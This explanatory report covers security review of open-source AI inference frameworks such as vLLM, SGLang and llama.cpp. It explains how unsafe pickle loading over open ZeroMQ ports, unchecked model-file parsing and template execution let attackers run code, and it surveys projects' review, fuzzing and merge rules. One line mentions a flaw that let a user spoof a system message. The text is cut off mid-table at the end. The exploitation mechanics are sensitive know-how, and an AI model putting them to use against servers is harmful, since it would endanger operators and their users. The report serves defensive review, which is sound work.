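# Security review of open-source AI inference frameworks

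## What inference frameworks are and what reviewing them involves

An inference framework is software that loads a trained AI model and uses it to answer requests. A trained model is a set of files, mostly long arrays of numbers called weights. The framework reads those files into memory, takes in a user's question, runs the arithmetic on a graphics processing unit (GPU) and sends back the answer. Ideally it serves many users at once, since GPUs are expensive. The best-known frameworks are vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama and TensorRT-LLM. All five are open source, so anyone can read the code, run it and propose changes.

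Inference frameworks are also network servers, a longtime target for attackers. Whether developers review the code well enough before releasing it depends a good deal on which parts of the program an attacker can reach, so it helps to look first at how a server works inside.

### One request, from arrival to reply

In vLLM, for example, a request first reaches the API server, a process that handles HTTP, according to the project's *Architecture Overview*. The API server turns the text into tokens (the numbered word fragments a model works on) and loads any images or audio in the request. It then sends everything over ZeroMQ, a messaging library, to another process called the engine core, where a scheduler selects which waiting requests run in the next step.

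The engine core also manages the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Majidi, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving*, point out that this cache can grow with each request and limits how many requests a server can process together. Frameworks therefore work hard to share and reuse it. Worker processes, one per GPU, hold the model's weights and do the computing. New tokens return along the request's path to the API server, which streams them to the user as text.

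A machine with four GPUs typically runs six of these processes. A machine with eight GPUs and four parallel copies of the model runs 17, and each of the four API servers connects to each of the four engine cores. If a model is too large for one machine, it runs across several, and some of the messages then cross a network. Other frameworks differ in detail, but AMD's engine ATOM follows vLLM's design and also puts ZeroMQ between the user-facing part and the GPU workers, as AMD's *ATOM architecture guide* shows.

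### Where outside data gets in

The most obvious entry point for an attack is the API. A request carries text, but it can also carry numerical settings, links to media, audio files and precomputed embeddings (the numerical form in which a model takes in words or pictures). Each of these needs its own checks. vLLM's *Security* explains that an embedding of a few hundred bytes can expand into hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and that a link can make the server contact internal services that the requester should not be able to reach. vLLM limits the size of embeddings by default but leaves it to whoever runs the server to restrict links.

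Attackers can also target a framework through the files it loads. These include model weights (often downloaded from a public site), adapters (small add-on files that adjust a model's behavior), and the framework's own caches of compiled code. Loading a model file can run code if the file is in a format such as pickle, Python's built-in serialization format. vLLM loads files from its cache directories without cryptographically checking that they are intact, so someone who can write to those directories may be able to run code on the server.

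A review also covers the messages sent between processes and machines. In vLLM, all traffic between machines is insecure by default. Part of it relies on PyTorch Distributed, a component of the PyTorch machine-learning library that doesn't encrypt messages or check who is connecting. When vLLM starts this component over TCP, the ordinary internet transport, it opens a port that listens on every network interface. This can happen even if vLLM is running on only one machine. A reviewer can easily approve an internal channel like this without close scrutiny because nobody expects outsiders to connect, but they can if the network lets them reach the port.

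### What an attacker stands to gain

The worst outcome is remote code execution, where an attacker runs chosen code on the server over the network. The attacker then has access to more or less everything the server does, including GPU time, which is worth money. The model weights may be public, but they may also be a company's private model and its main asset. The attacker can also read users' prompts, which may contain source code, contracts and medical questions. Credentials are often within reach too. When vLLM runs across several machines with the cluster software Ray, it copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the workers, and operators commonly keep access tokens and cloud storage keys in those variables.

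An attacker can do damage without running code on the machine. Some of vLLM's control functions run on the same web server as the API, but its access key doesn't protect them. In certain configurations, they let a caller pause the server or update the model's weights. An attacker who updated the weights could change the answers every user gets.

### The main frameworks and who maintains them

vLLM came out of the University of California, Berkeley, and the PyTorch Foundation now hosts it under its own governance. In January 2026 its creators launched a company around it, Inferact, as StorageNewsletter (2026) reported. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, calls it the most widely used open-source engine of its kind, with more than 5.6 million monthly installations through Python's package manager. Luu works at Inferact, but the outside evidence fits. Majidi and colleagues searched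 GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, for Python projects that import each of several frameworks. After they dropped the obscure, inactive and one-person projects, 1,821 remained for vLLM, 54 for SGLang and 15 for TensorRT-LLM.

Those counts probably exaggerate the gap in actual use. SGLang reports running on more than 400,000 GPUs, and Smith, a core vLLM maintainer, puts vLLM's figure at over 500,000 in *Project Update*. Both numbers come from the projects themselves. If they are even roughly right, SGLang runs in fewer but much larger installations. The non-profit LMSYS hosts SGLang. Ying Sheng, who co-wrote the original SGLang paper, now heads the company RadixArk, according to the speaker list for SGLang's summit (SGLang, 2026).

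llama.cpp has humbler origins. Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023 to run a language model on a laptop, and Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, quotes Gerganov's first description of it as "hacked in an evening". By mid-November 2026 it had 135,200 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 1,742 contributors, by the count in Trendshift's *ggml-org/llama.cpp*. The company behind it, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for AI models, in February 2026. The same team still maintains the code, and Hugging Face supplies long-term resources, according to gihyo.jp's *llama.cpp開発を牽引してきたggml.aiがHugging Faceに合流* (2026).

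Ollama builds on llama.cpp and makes it easier to use by letting developers download and start a model with one command. More than 8.9 million developers use it each month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform* (2026). Ollama Inc., which maintains it, has a team of 14, according to Open Source For You's *Ollama Secures $65M Series B For Local AI Developer Tools* (2026). That is a small team to both write and review the code.

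TensorRT-LLM belongs to the chipmaker NVIDIA, which develops it openly on GitHub, according to NVIDIA's *TensorRT LLM*. The project had 14,393 stars in August 2026 and had merged 705 pull requests in 30 days, according to Good First Issue's *Repository Issues*.

The field is also narrowing. Hugging Face has put its own server into maintenance mode and now recommends alternatives including vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp (Hugging Face, *Text Generation Inference*). A serious flaw in one of these few codebases therefore affects a large share of the people who run open models.

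### Kinds of checking

A change to an open-source project normally starts as a pull request, a proposed edit that others can read and comment on. A maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes, then approves it or asks for more work. This review is the only routine check that considers what the change is for, so it can stop a bad idea, such as a new network port with no authentication. But reviewers mostly look at the edited lines, and the danger may be in how those lines interact with older code in another process. Review also depends on the reviewer's expertise. An expert in GPU arithmetic may approve a fast new way to move data between machines without considering who else could connect to it.

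Projects also run automated tests, but these do not amount to a security review. vLLM's suite has 266 jobs in 37 groups. Luu explains that a release candidate must pass the full test suite, a speed benchmark and an evaluation of the accuracy of the model's answers. These checks establish that the software works for ordinary users, but a server can work well for them and still let strangers take control of the machine. None of the three checks is specifically a search for security flaws, though a project may do that elsewhere. Linux Foundation's *vLLM*, an automated health profile, gives the project 80 out of 100, a score held down by its security posture. The score is weak evidence about the code's security, because it reflects known risks, supply-chain practices and the availability of maintainers, and can be computed without anyone reading the code.

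Static analysis is automatic inspection of source code for dangerous patterns, without running it. It takes little effort to run, covers every file, and is good at finding, for example, each place where a program loads pickle data. It is much worse at establishing whether an attacker's data can reach that place, especially when the data passes between processes through a socket. It also has trouble detecting missing checks, which don't leave a simple pattern to match. Analysts usually have to sort real findings from false alarms, and a team in a hurry may stop looking through them.

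Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to provoke failures. It works best on code that parses complicated files, especially in languages like C++, where a malformed file can corrupt memory. Much of llama.cpp is written in C++. Fuzzing is more limited on shared servers. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* that conventional fuzzers are good at finding crashes from malformed input, and API tests at finding errors in single requests, but that neither systematically tests what happens when valid requests overlap in time.

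A fuzzer that varies the timing and mixture of whole groups of requests found 15 potential vulnerabilities across vLLM and SGLang, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 10. In one experiment, a single client sending only permitted requests brought eight others nearly to a halt. Over 47 minutes, only 16 of their requests got even a first token, and the server reported no error. Fuzzing also needs a rule for recognizing failures. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes will miss a server that doesn't require a password when it should, because that flaw doesn't cause a crash.

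An independent audit is a planned search for flaws by people who did not write the code. Good auditors can question the design, follow data from one process to the next, and challenge the project's threat model, which states the attackers and inputs it defends against. An audit takes weeks of skilled work, and its findings can become outdated because it covers only one version of the code. vLLM, for example, merged 1,918 commits (individual recorded changes) in June 2026 alone.

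A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid report. It runs continuously and can bring in many more people than a project could hire, but these people choose what to examine based on the rewards and rules, so few will look at anything the rules exclude. They also mostly work on code that is already public, so their findings are more useful as evidence of what earlier checks missed than as a substitute for those checks.

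### When code counts as published, and what counts as adequate

Open-source code is published first when a change is merged into the public codebase, where anyone can read it and some people already run it, and again in a numbered release, which most users install. In vLLM, the release comes some time after the merge. Every other Monday, a release manager picks the commit with the healthiest test results and starts preparing a release from it. In llama.cpp, very little time separates the two. One update in the change log of PyPI's *llama cpp pydist*, a Python package that tracks the project, spans builds b8635 to b8646 and contains 10 commits, about one per build. vLLM therefore has a second chance to catch a flaw before it reaches most users, while llama.cpp depends almost entirely on review of the pull request.

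A flaw found later usually gets a CVE, which is a public identifier, and often a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. The score depends on stated assumptions about how the attacker gets access and what harm results, so those assumptions deserve as much attention as the number. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) gives a score of 9.1 to a vLLM flaw that let callers use the API without the required key, assuming an attacker anywhere on the network with no login. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* gives only 8.0 to a remote code execution flaw in how an older vLLM engine passes messages between machines. Running code on the machine is the worse outcome, but this score assumes an attacker who is already on a neighboring network and has some privileges there.

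A fair test of security review is whether checks before release catch well-known kinds of serious flaw on interfaces an attacker can reach. The existence of CVEs alone doesn't show that review is inadequate, because no amount of checking catches everything. Under this test, a project can be excused for missing something like the timing failures that Zhao and colleagues needed a new tool to find, but not for loading pickle data from an open network port, a danger Python programmers have known about for many years. A quick repair after release doesn't count towards passing, however much it helps users. People will argue about which interfaces an attacker can reach, because a port that is harmless on an isolated network can be open to attack on a badly configured one.

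Some flaws are hard to classify. The missing-key flaw in vLLM was an authentication bypass, a familiar kind of flaw, in the interface meant for outside users. It was present from version 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. The cause lay partly in Starlette, a web library that vLLM uses, and in how Starlette trusts the web server beneath it, so a careful reviewer who read only vLLM's own code could have missed it.

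## How unsafe deserialization and open ports let attackers run code

Loading pickle data from an open network port is a flaw that is much easier to classify. The dangerous line is in the framework's own code, and anyone who can reach the port may be able to take over the server. Reviewers can still miss this flaw because the code that opens the port and the code that loads the data each look fairly ordinary and may be in different files.

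### Why loading a pickle can run code

A running Python program keeps its data as objects. A request, for instance, might be an object holding some text, a few settings and an arrival time. To send it to another process, the program converts it to bytes (serialization), and the receiver rebuilds the object from them (deserialization). A plain format such as JSON can represent only text, numbers, lists and similar simple values. Pickle can save and restore a far wider range of Python objects, including instances of classes the programmer defined.

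It manages this by storing instructions for rebuilding the object. Loading goes roughly as follows:

1. The loader comes to the name of a class or function, together with the module that contains it.
2. It imports the module if necessary and looks up the name.
3. It reads the arguments that the pickle supplies.
4. It calls the class or function with those arguments and keeps the result as part of the rebuilt object.
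5. It repeats this until the instructions run out, then hands the finished object to the program.

In a legitimate pickle, the name in step 1 usually belongs to a class that builds a harmless object. But by default, the loader will import any class or function named in the data. Python's standard library includes functions that start other programs and delete files, so an attacker can name one of those instead, without having to put any of their own code on the server.

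A class can define how its objects are rebuilt through a special method called `__reduce__`, which returns something to call and the arguments to call it with. The method runs on the sender's side when the pickle is made, and only its results are sent, although some descriptions of these flaws suggest that the receiving program looks for `__reduce__` on the incoming object. The absence of a suspicious `__reduce__` in a server's code is therefore not evidence that the server is safe.

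These risks are well documented. The Python documentation's *pickle* page warns in bold type that the module "is not secure" and tells programmers never to load data that could have come from an untrusted source. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains that a pickle stores instructions as well as data, and that the loader executes them during deserialization. Any check on the finished object comes too late because the instructions have already run.

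JSON has no equivalent of step 4. The Python documentation says that loading untrusted JSON does not "in itself" let an attacker run code. A program can still create that risk by using the loaded data unsafely.

### The two lines inside recv_pyobj()

ZeroMQ itself moves only bytes. PyZMQ, the library that makes it available in Python, adds some convenience methods, including `recv_pyobj()`, which receives a Python object. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*, a security company's account of a flaw in Meta's Llama Stack, prints the whole body of the method:

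```python
msg = self.recv(flags)
return self._deserialize(msg, pickle.loads)
```

The first line waits for a message. The second passes its bytes to `pickle.loads`, the standard function for loading a pickle from memory. The code doesn't check who sent the message before loading it. PyZMQ now includes a warning that calling `recv_pyobj()` means "explicitly trusting incoming messages with full arbitrary code execution". However, a reviewer reading a pull request sees only that call, and the word "pickle" may not appear anywhere in the change.

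Developers most likely chose pickle because it is convenient. Inference frameworks pass complicated objects between their processes, and those objects change as people add features. Pickle lets a developer add a field to a request and send it immediately, whereas a stricter format requires someone to define the message, convert each unusual type and keep the sender and receiver consistent.

Speed is a weaker reason to use pickle than it seems. Pickle has an efficient binary encoding and an optimizer written in C, and its newest version can keep large blocks of data outside the main stream to avoid copying them, which could matter a lot for images or big arrays of numbers. But `recv_pyobj()` is a basic wrapper that doesn't use this feature, and PyZMQ describes such methods as intended for convenience and demonstration, "not for performance or safety".

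Developers who adopted the method early have a partial excuse, because PyZMQ strengthened its documentation only after Oligo Security reported the Llama Stack flaw. The change log for PyZMQ 26.2.1 discourages the method but does not deprecate it, so old code still works. However, those developers could have read the method's two lines of source code. PyZMQ's maintainer told Oligo Security that the method was only for trusted sources, and that Meta, not PyZMQ, had chosen to use it on an open socket.

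### Three conditions for an attack

For a network message to run code in this way, three things have to be true:

- The attacker can reach the socket, the program's endpoint for network messages.
- The program accepts messages without authenticating the sender.
- The loader can run code.

Whether an attacker can reach a program depends partly on its bind address, the network address it listens on. A program bound to 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from its own machine. One bound to 0.0.0.0, or to `tcp://*` in ZeroMQ, accepts them on every network the machine is on. A firewall may still block outsiders, but then the server's safety depends on something outside the code under review. A socket that connects outward opens no listening port, but the code using it will still load whatever the machine at the other end sends, so a reviewer has to ask about that machine too.

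The following fragment is invented, but it resembles a worker process that receives jobs from the rest of a framework:

```python
1  context = zmq.Context()
2  socket = context.socket(zmq.PULL)
3  socket.bind("tcp://0.0.0.0:5600")
4  while True:
5      job = socket.recv_pyobj()
6      if isinstance(job, Job):
7          queue.append(job)
```

Lines 1 and 2 create a socket that only receives, and the reviewer should check who is allowed to send to it. ZeroMQ can encrypt and authenticate connections through a mechanism called CURVE, but the programmer has to switch it on, and this code doesn't. The one-way design gives no protection, because an attacker doesn't need a reply.

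The right address in line 3 depends on which machines need to connect. If every process runs on one machine, 0.0.0.0 is a mistake. If the framework spans several machines, the address may be necessary, and the other two conditions matter more. An unusual port number doesn't help much, because anyone who connects to a ZeroMQ socket can recognize it. Oligo Security used this to find thousands of them exposed to the public internet, which shows that operators often leave such ports open. The total doesn't measure how many machines are vulnerable, because only some of the sockets clearly belonged to inference servers and an exposed socket doesn't necessarily load pickles.

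A malformed message would make line 5 raise an error that nothing catches, which would end the loop and stop the worker from taking jobs. This flaw is less serious than remote code execution, but anyone who can connect could trigger it.

The main problem is on line 5, where loading the pickle runs any instructions it contains. Line 6 discards anything that isn't a `Job`, but this check comes too late because those instructions have already run. Fixing line 5 would still leave open what a stranger could do with a valid job at line 7.

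Removing any one of the three conditions changes the result, though in different ways:

| Change to the fragment | Who could still run code by sending a pickle | What else remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bind to 127.0.0.1 | Other users and programs on the same machine | The worker can no longer take jobs directly from other machines |
| Check a signature before loading | Anyone who has the signing key | Outsiders can still send junk for the program to reject |
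| Replace pickle with JSON | Nobody | Strangers can still submit false jobs or stop the loop with a bad message |

The second change works only if the receiver checks the message before loading the pickle. A common method is HMAC, in which sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a short code from the message, and the receiver recomputes the code to check it. PyZMQ publishes an example that follows this order, but it won't run as printed because it misspells a standard module's name. HMAC doesn't hide the message or, by itself, stop someone from recording a signed message and sending it again.

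Meta fixed the flaw in Llama Stack by replacing pickle with JSON, while NVIDIA added HMAC to TensorRT-LLM. JSON is the stronger fix in one respect, because it still protects the system if an attacker steals the HMAC key. Using both is better still, since each guards against a different mistake.

A reachable port and missing authentication can also expose dangerous operations that don't involve pickle. *LIMA*, by Sen, Longoria and Liu, collected 60 publicly disclosed flaws in llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and a fourth framework, LocalAI. Three involved a llama.cpp service that lets one machine run calculations for another. The service accepted requests from any network client, and a request could include a raw memory address, which let the sender read and write memory on the server.

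### Other loaders that can run code

Searching only for `pickle.loads` will miss many other unsafe calls. Dill, a third-party library, extends pickle to objects that the standard module can't handle, such as small unnamed functions. It uses the same basic mechanism, so loading untrusted data with it is just as dangerous.

Frameworks sometimes use pickle indirectly, through another component. Sen and colleagues attribute seven of the 25 vLLM flaws in their collection to unsafe deserialization between processes. Six involved direct use of pickle, over ZeroMQ sockets, shared memory and other channels. The seventh came from PyTorch's TCPStore, which lets processes share small pieces of data and used pickle internally. A reviewer reading only vLLM's own code would have found no call to pickle at that point.

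Model files can also contain pickles, and many programs read model weights with PyTorch's `torch.load` function, which relies on the format. The attacker needs no open port in this case, so instead of the first two conditions, the risk depends on where the file came from and whether anyone checked its origin. Files that seem to belong to the framework itself carry the same risk. One of the SGLang flaws published in 2026 was in a script that replays saved crash records, which were pickles.

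OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records that a malicious file loaded with PyTorch's `torch.load` could run code in version 2.5.1 and earlier, even with `weights_only=True`, a setting that restricts what the function may rebuild. Version 2.6.0 fixed the problem. PyTorch's documentation had described the setting as safe, so it would be harsh to blame a framework's reviewers for requiring it before the disclosure. Reviewers who approved a plain `pickle.loads` on an open port had no such advice to rely on.

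A model file can also run code even if it contains no pickle data. Many models come with a chat template, a short text that formats a conversation the way the model expects. Templates are often written in Jinja2, a small language that can evaluate expressions. llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, read the template from the model file and ran it without a sandbox (a restricted environment that blocks dangerous operations), so a malicious template could run code on the user's machine. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* (2026) scores the flaw at 9.6. The general question for a reviewer is whether any part of an incoming file or message can control what the program does next.

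### Memory errors in model-file parsers

In programs written in C and C++, a model file can also cause writes outside the memory the program reserved. llama.cpp, for example, stores models in a format called GGUF, which begins with a header containing numbers such as how many arrays the file holds and how large each one is. The program uses these numbers to decide how much memory to set aside and where to copy the data, so a false number can cause such a write if the program doesn't check it.

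This often goes wrong in multiplication, because a computer stores whole numbers in a fixed amount of space. Suppose a program stores a size in 8 bits, which can hold values from 0 to 255. If a file specifies 33 items of 8 bytes each, the true size is 264 bytes, but the stored result wraps around to 8. The program then reserves room for one item and copies in 33, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Real programs normally use 32 or 64 bits, so the numbers are much bigger, but the error is the same.

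Overwriting memory often crashes the program, but a careful attacker may be able to overwrite something that controls what the program does next, and so run code. This is usually harder and less reliable than abusing pickle, which is designed to run functions. A developer can keep GGUF and check every number before using it, but checking after `pickle.loads` is too late because loading the file can already have run the attacker's code.

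Sen and colleagues found 11 disclosed flaws of this kind in llama.cpp. Five were overflows of reserved memory and three were errors in calculating sizes. Ollama's own code is largely in Go, which prevents most such overwriting, but the same sort of unchecked number still caused crashes, a milder consequence. Two of its flaws came from division by zero, two from attempts to reserve unlimited memory, and three from damaged or cut-off files.

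### One flaw, scores of 6.3 and 9.3

The flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's open-source framework for building applications on its Llama models, met all three conditions. Besides the main API, the default inference code ran a second server to pass messages between processes, and that server used `recv_pyobj()` without authentication. The flaw, CVE-2024-50050, has a CVSS score of 6.3 in some places and 9.3 in others. On the scale used by NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium and those from 9.0 up are critical. A company that patches critical flaws first would fix this one sooner if it relied on the higher score.

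The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the 6.3 score, according to the full record in GCVE (2024), a public database of flaws. Oligo Security attributes the score to Meta, but Meta's part of the record contains no score. The security company Snyk gave the flaw 9.3 under version 4.0 of CVSS and 9.8 under version 3.1, the version CISA used.

Each score has a vector that lists the assumptions behind it. The table shows CISA's vector beside the one OSV gives for the PyTorch flaw described above. OSV's vector also scores 9.3 in version 4.0, and it lists the usual assumptions for remote code execution without a login.

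| Assumption | CISA's 6.3 (version 3.1) | A vector scoring 9.3 (version 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network |
| Complexity of the attack | Low | Low |
| Special conditions on the target | Not a separate term | None |
| Privileges needed beforehand | Low | None |
| Action needed from a user | None | None |
| Effect on other systems | Scope unchanged | None |
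| Loss of confidentiality | Low | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | High |
| Loss of availability | Low | High |

The scores differ mainly because of disagreements over privileges and the three kinds of harm, and the change of CVSS version explains very little. Mend.io's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024) also uses version 4.0 but, like CISA, assumes low privileges and low harm, and it scores the flaw at only 5.3.

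Version 3.1 has simple enough arithmetic to show how much each disagreement matters. Every assumption has a fixed numerical value. When the scope is unchanged, the formulas are:

```text
Exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction
Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))
Score = Exploitability + Impact, rounded up to one decimal place
```

C, I and A stand for losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0.22 if low and 0.56 if high. CISA's assumptions give 2.84 for exploitability and 3.37 for impact, and the total of 6.21 rounds up to 6.3. The score rises to 7.3 if the attacker needs no privileges, or to 8.8 if the attacker still needs low privileges but all three losses are high. Both changes together give 9.8, and no other set of assumptions with an unchanged scope produces that score. Most of the gap therefore comes from how much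 harm each scorer thought the attacker could do.

Snyk's higher scores fit the flaw better. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, defines low privileges as basic user capabilities on the vulnerable system, and an attacker needs none to use an unauthenticated socket. Having to get onto an internal network first doesn't change this, because FIRST tells scorers to assume a vulnerable configuration and account for a particular site's firewall in a separate, local adjustment. An attacker who runs code in the server process can also cause serious losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

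CISA's own entry also casts doubt on the 6.3 score it lists. It includes a separate assessment that rates the technical impact as "total", which is hard to reconcile with low ratings for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2025) repeated the score and its vector, but called the flaw critical and told readers to patch immediately.

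## How much review projects do before merging code

A reviewer who knew how pickle works could have spotted many of the flaws described above before the code was merged. Whether such a reviewer reads each change depends on the project's merge rules and how strictly maintainers follow them. The broadest evidence on this comes from a survey, begun in late 2024, of 25 popular AI projects.

### The survey of 25 AI projects

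Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on open-source software, paid for the survey. Ada Logics, a security company, did the work with support from the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF). Korczynski and Korczynski, both of Ada Logics, chose the projects for their popularity, their activity on GitHub and their relevance to AI development. They examined each project's working practices and past flaws, then spent four hours reading its code. They didn't coordinate with the maintainers beforehand, so nobody had a chance to tidy up first. Their results describe late 2024 and early 2025:

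| Practice | Projects, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Consistently reviewed all pull requests over longer periods | 0 |
| Ran security static analysis on every commit | 1 |
| Had security static analysis, but did not run it on every commit | 5 |
| Ran no security static analysis | 19 |
| Had fuzz tests, but did not run them continuously | 2 |
| Had no security policy | 16 |
| Used a tool that proposes updates to dependencies | 11 |
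| Had dependencies with known flaws | 20 |

A security policy tells outsiders how to report a flaw privately. Without one, a researcher may publish the flaw before anyone can fix it, or not bother to report it. Five projects had at least 100 dependencies (outside packages a project relies on) with known flaws. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because in a few projects nearly all of these dependencies were in example code that users were unlikely to deploy.

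Approvals were common, but many projects also merged some changes without review. Long discussions and repeated rounds of comments were rare or absent in many of them.

The code reading took about 100 hours and revealed ten flaws specific to AI applications. One let a user disguise a message as a higher-priority system message. Korczynski and Korczynski present the four-hour limit as a way to show what minimal effort can find. They concentrated on a published list of risks in language-model applications, so their review provides little evidence of how many pickle or memory flaws the projects contained.

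Thirteen of the 25 projects had at least one CVE from the previous two years, all for traditional kinds of flaws. The other 12 had none, but they also showed no sign of earlier security work, so the lack of CVEs may only mean that nobody had looked for flaws.

In the survey, Ada Logics wrote fuzz tests for one project written in a memory-unsafe language (one that allows the overwriting errors described earlier) and added it to OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs such tests continuously. The tests found nearly 50 bugs in the published code, at least 10 of them relevant to security. Fuzzing is a standard technique that the developers could have used before release.

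### How far the survey applies to serving software

Only five of the 25 projects are closely related to inference frameworks. Ada Logics classed llama.cpp, Ollama and GPT4All as platforms for running language models, and LangServe as model serving. The fifth is Ray, which is cluster software. The sample did not include vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM or Triton, NVIDIA's general model server. Eight of the projects were training tools, and others were chat applications, agents and coding assistants.

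The survey also doesn't attribute results to individual projects, so only findings that hold for all 25 can be applied to a specific one. This means neither llama.cpp nor Ollama consistently reviewed every pull request at the time or had continuous fuzzing when the survey began. Only two projects in the sample had any fuzz tests, so at least three of the five projects closest to serving had none.

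The other counts give almost no information about those five. All five could be among the six projects with some static analysis, and also among the nine with a security policy. It would be a mistake to quote "19 out of 25" as an estimate of how many inference frameworks lack static analysis.

Korczynski and Korczynski consider a project healthy if two maintainers approve each pull request and neither of them wrote any of it. They chose this standard to defend against people who try to get malicious code merged. It makes sense for that purpose, because an attacker who takes over one maintainer's account still needs to convince two others. But the flaws in the last section look like honest mistakes, and one reviewer who understands pickle is more likely to catch those than two who don't.

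Korczynski and Korczynski also combine two findings, that no project consistently reviewed all its pull requests and that none consistently required two approvals. A project that obtained one careful approval for every change would fail only the second test. Still, they found that many projects merged changes without any review, which would fall short of almost any standard.

### How mature projects compare

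Mature projects outside AI don't reliably meet such standards either. Projects can be compared using Scorecard, an automated tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that grades their security practices. Its code-review check measures the share of recent changes that someone approved, a weaker requirement than two independent approvals.

*OpenSSF Scorecard* (Brehler, 2024) reports that LLVM, a compiler project behind much of the world's software, had low scores in April 2024 on high-risk checks including code review and branch protection. Branch protection is the GitHub setting that can block a merge until someone approves it.

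AReaL, an AI project with maintainers at Tsinghua University and Ant Group, requires two approvals for every pull request. OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of tools for monitoring software, aims for two on documentation that several of its groups own together. Under its *SIG practices for approver and maintainers*, though, a maintainer may merge at their own discretion if the second group doesn't respond, generally after two weeks.

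These examples are scattered, and none repeats the survey's measurement on a mature project. But they make it hard to argue that AI projects are unusually careless for lacking a two-approval rule. The lack of static analysis and fuzzing is harder to excuse, because those tools don't require a second maintainer's time.

Some of the basic gaps have probably narrowed since the survey. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) describes a fund that gave 67 open-source projects an average of $10,000 each in its third round. Almost all of them had GitHub's core security features enabled by the end, but a project can enable those features without anyone reading pull requests more carefully.

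### Merge rules in 2026

The best recent evidence for the main inference frameworks is their own review rules. These are weaker evidence than the survey's record of actual merges, because maintainers don't always follow them, but they show how much review a change is supposed to get.

vLLM requires one approval from a committer, its term for a person with merge rights. People listed as owners of particular files "should" review changes to those files, according to vLLM's *Governance Process*, as it stood in July 2026. The five lead maintainers can merge trivial changes and urgent fixes directly. They can also override failed automated tests if the failure has nothing to do with the change. If AI helped write a change, the person submitting it must review every changed line, which adds a reader but not an independent one.

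The same document lists five design values: performance, ease of use, wide coverage of models and hardware, readiness for production, and extensibility. Security isn't among them, or among the criteria for becoming a committer, which are expertise in an area of the code, sustained contributions, and leadership in the community. Some committers surely know a lot about security, but the rules don't ensure that one of them sees a change that opens a port.

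SGLang's written rule is stricter. Under its June 2026 maintenance document, each protected file in a change needs approval from at least one of that file's code owners. But Merge Oncalls, who move pull requests along, can bypass this protection when tests are unreliable or reviewers are slow to respond. The second reason matters more for security because it allows merging a change that the required reviewer hasn't looked at. vLLM's override covers only failed tests, although its exception for trivial changes and urgent fixes can also remove the need for a second person.

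SGLang's maintainers treat this as temporary. They say they have many Merge Oncalls mainly because the tests are flaky and the code-owner list is too coarse, and they hope bypasses will become rare. For now, anyone who bypasses the checks and breaks the main branch loses their privileges for at least two days. The document has no similar penalty for merging a security flaw. It divides the code into 12 areas, none of them security, and lists one Merge Oncall for the area that includes the API code, compared with three people for the scheduler.

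Under the September 2025 version of llama.cpp's *CONTRIBUTING.md*, maintainers merge pull requests after the code owners approve them. By January 2026, the project also told maintainers to have "a good understanding of the changes" before merging. It had code-owner and security-policy files that month, according to repository data in Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. Its *Security Policy* asks researchers to report flaws privately and wait at least 90 days before publishing them. It also invites collaborators to help review those reports, because the maintainers are volunteers working on a "reasonable-effort basis".

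llama.cpp now has continuous fuzzing, which none of the 25 projects had when the survey began. It may be the project to which Ada Logics added fuzzing, since it uses C and C++ and later appeared in OSS-Fuzz, but the survey doesn't identify that project. Fuzz Introspector (2026), a tool that measures how much code fuzzing reaches, reported six fuzz targets for llama.cpp on April 12. A fuzz target is a small program that feeds generated inputs to one part of the software.

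| Fuzz target | Share of reachable functions that ran |
|---|---|
| Converting JSON schemas to grammars | 76.3% |
| Applying chat templates | 70.6% |
| Running inference | 22.8% |
| Parsing grammars | 14.4% |
| Loading a model | 5.5% |
| Loading a model from structured input | 5.5% |

The lowest figures are for the two targets that focus on loading models, one of the main ways an attacker's data gets into llama.cpp. Both get stuck early. Of the 7,681 function calls in the basic loading target's code, 7,449 lie behind a single point that the generated inputs did not get past. The inference target, which also loads a model, gets further, but all the targets together ran only 87 of the 1,942 lines in the function that reads a model's settings.

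None of the six reaches the HTTP server or the service with the raw-memory-address flaws described earlier. The fuzzing is useful, but it mostly covers code that doesn't contain the flaws that matter most here. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) describe ten flaws they found in llama.cpp from outside the project.

Ollama's current rules are harder to establish. Ollama was one of the 25 projects, so the finding about unreviewed pull requests applied to it in late 2024 and early 2025, but its 14-person company may work differently now. Companies can impose stricter procedures because they employ the reviewers. MindIE SD, inference software for Huawei's Ascend chips, separates three roles, according to its *Governance*. Reviewers give technical feedback, approvers check the technical quality, test evidence and documentation of changes that are ready to merge, and "branch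 keepers" authorize the final merge. NVIDIA may not work the same way on TensorRT-LLM.

The table puts these practices together. A dash means that the practice isn't established, so the project may or may not have it.

| Project | Approval before merging | Code owners | Static analysis | Fuzzing | Security policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | One committer, with exceptions (July 2026) | Should review their files (July 2026) | Automatic check on pickle | — | Yes (September 2025) |
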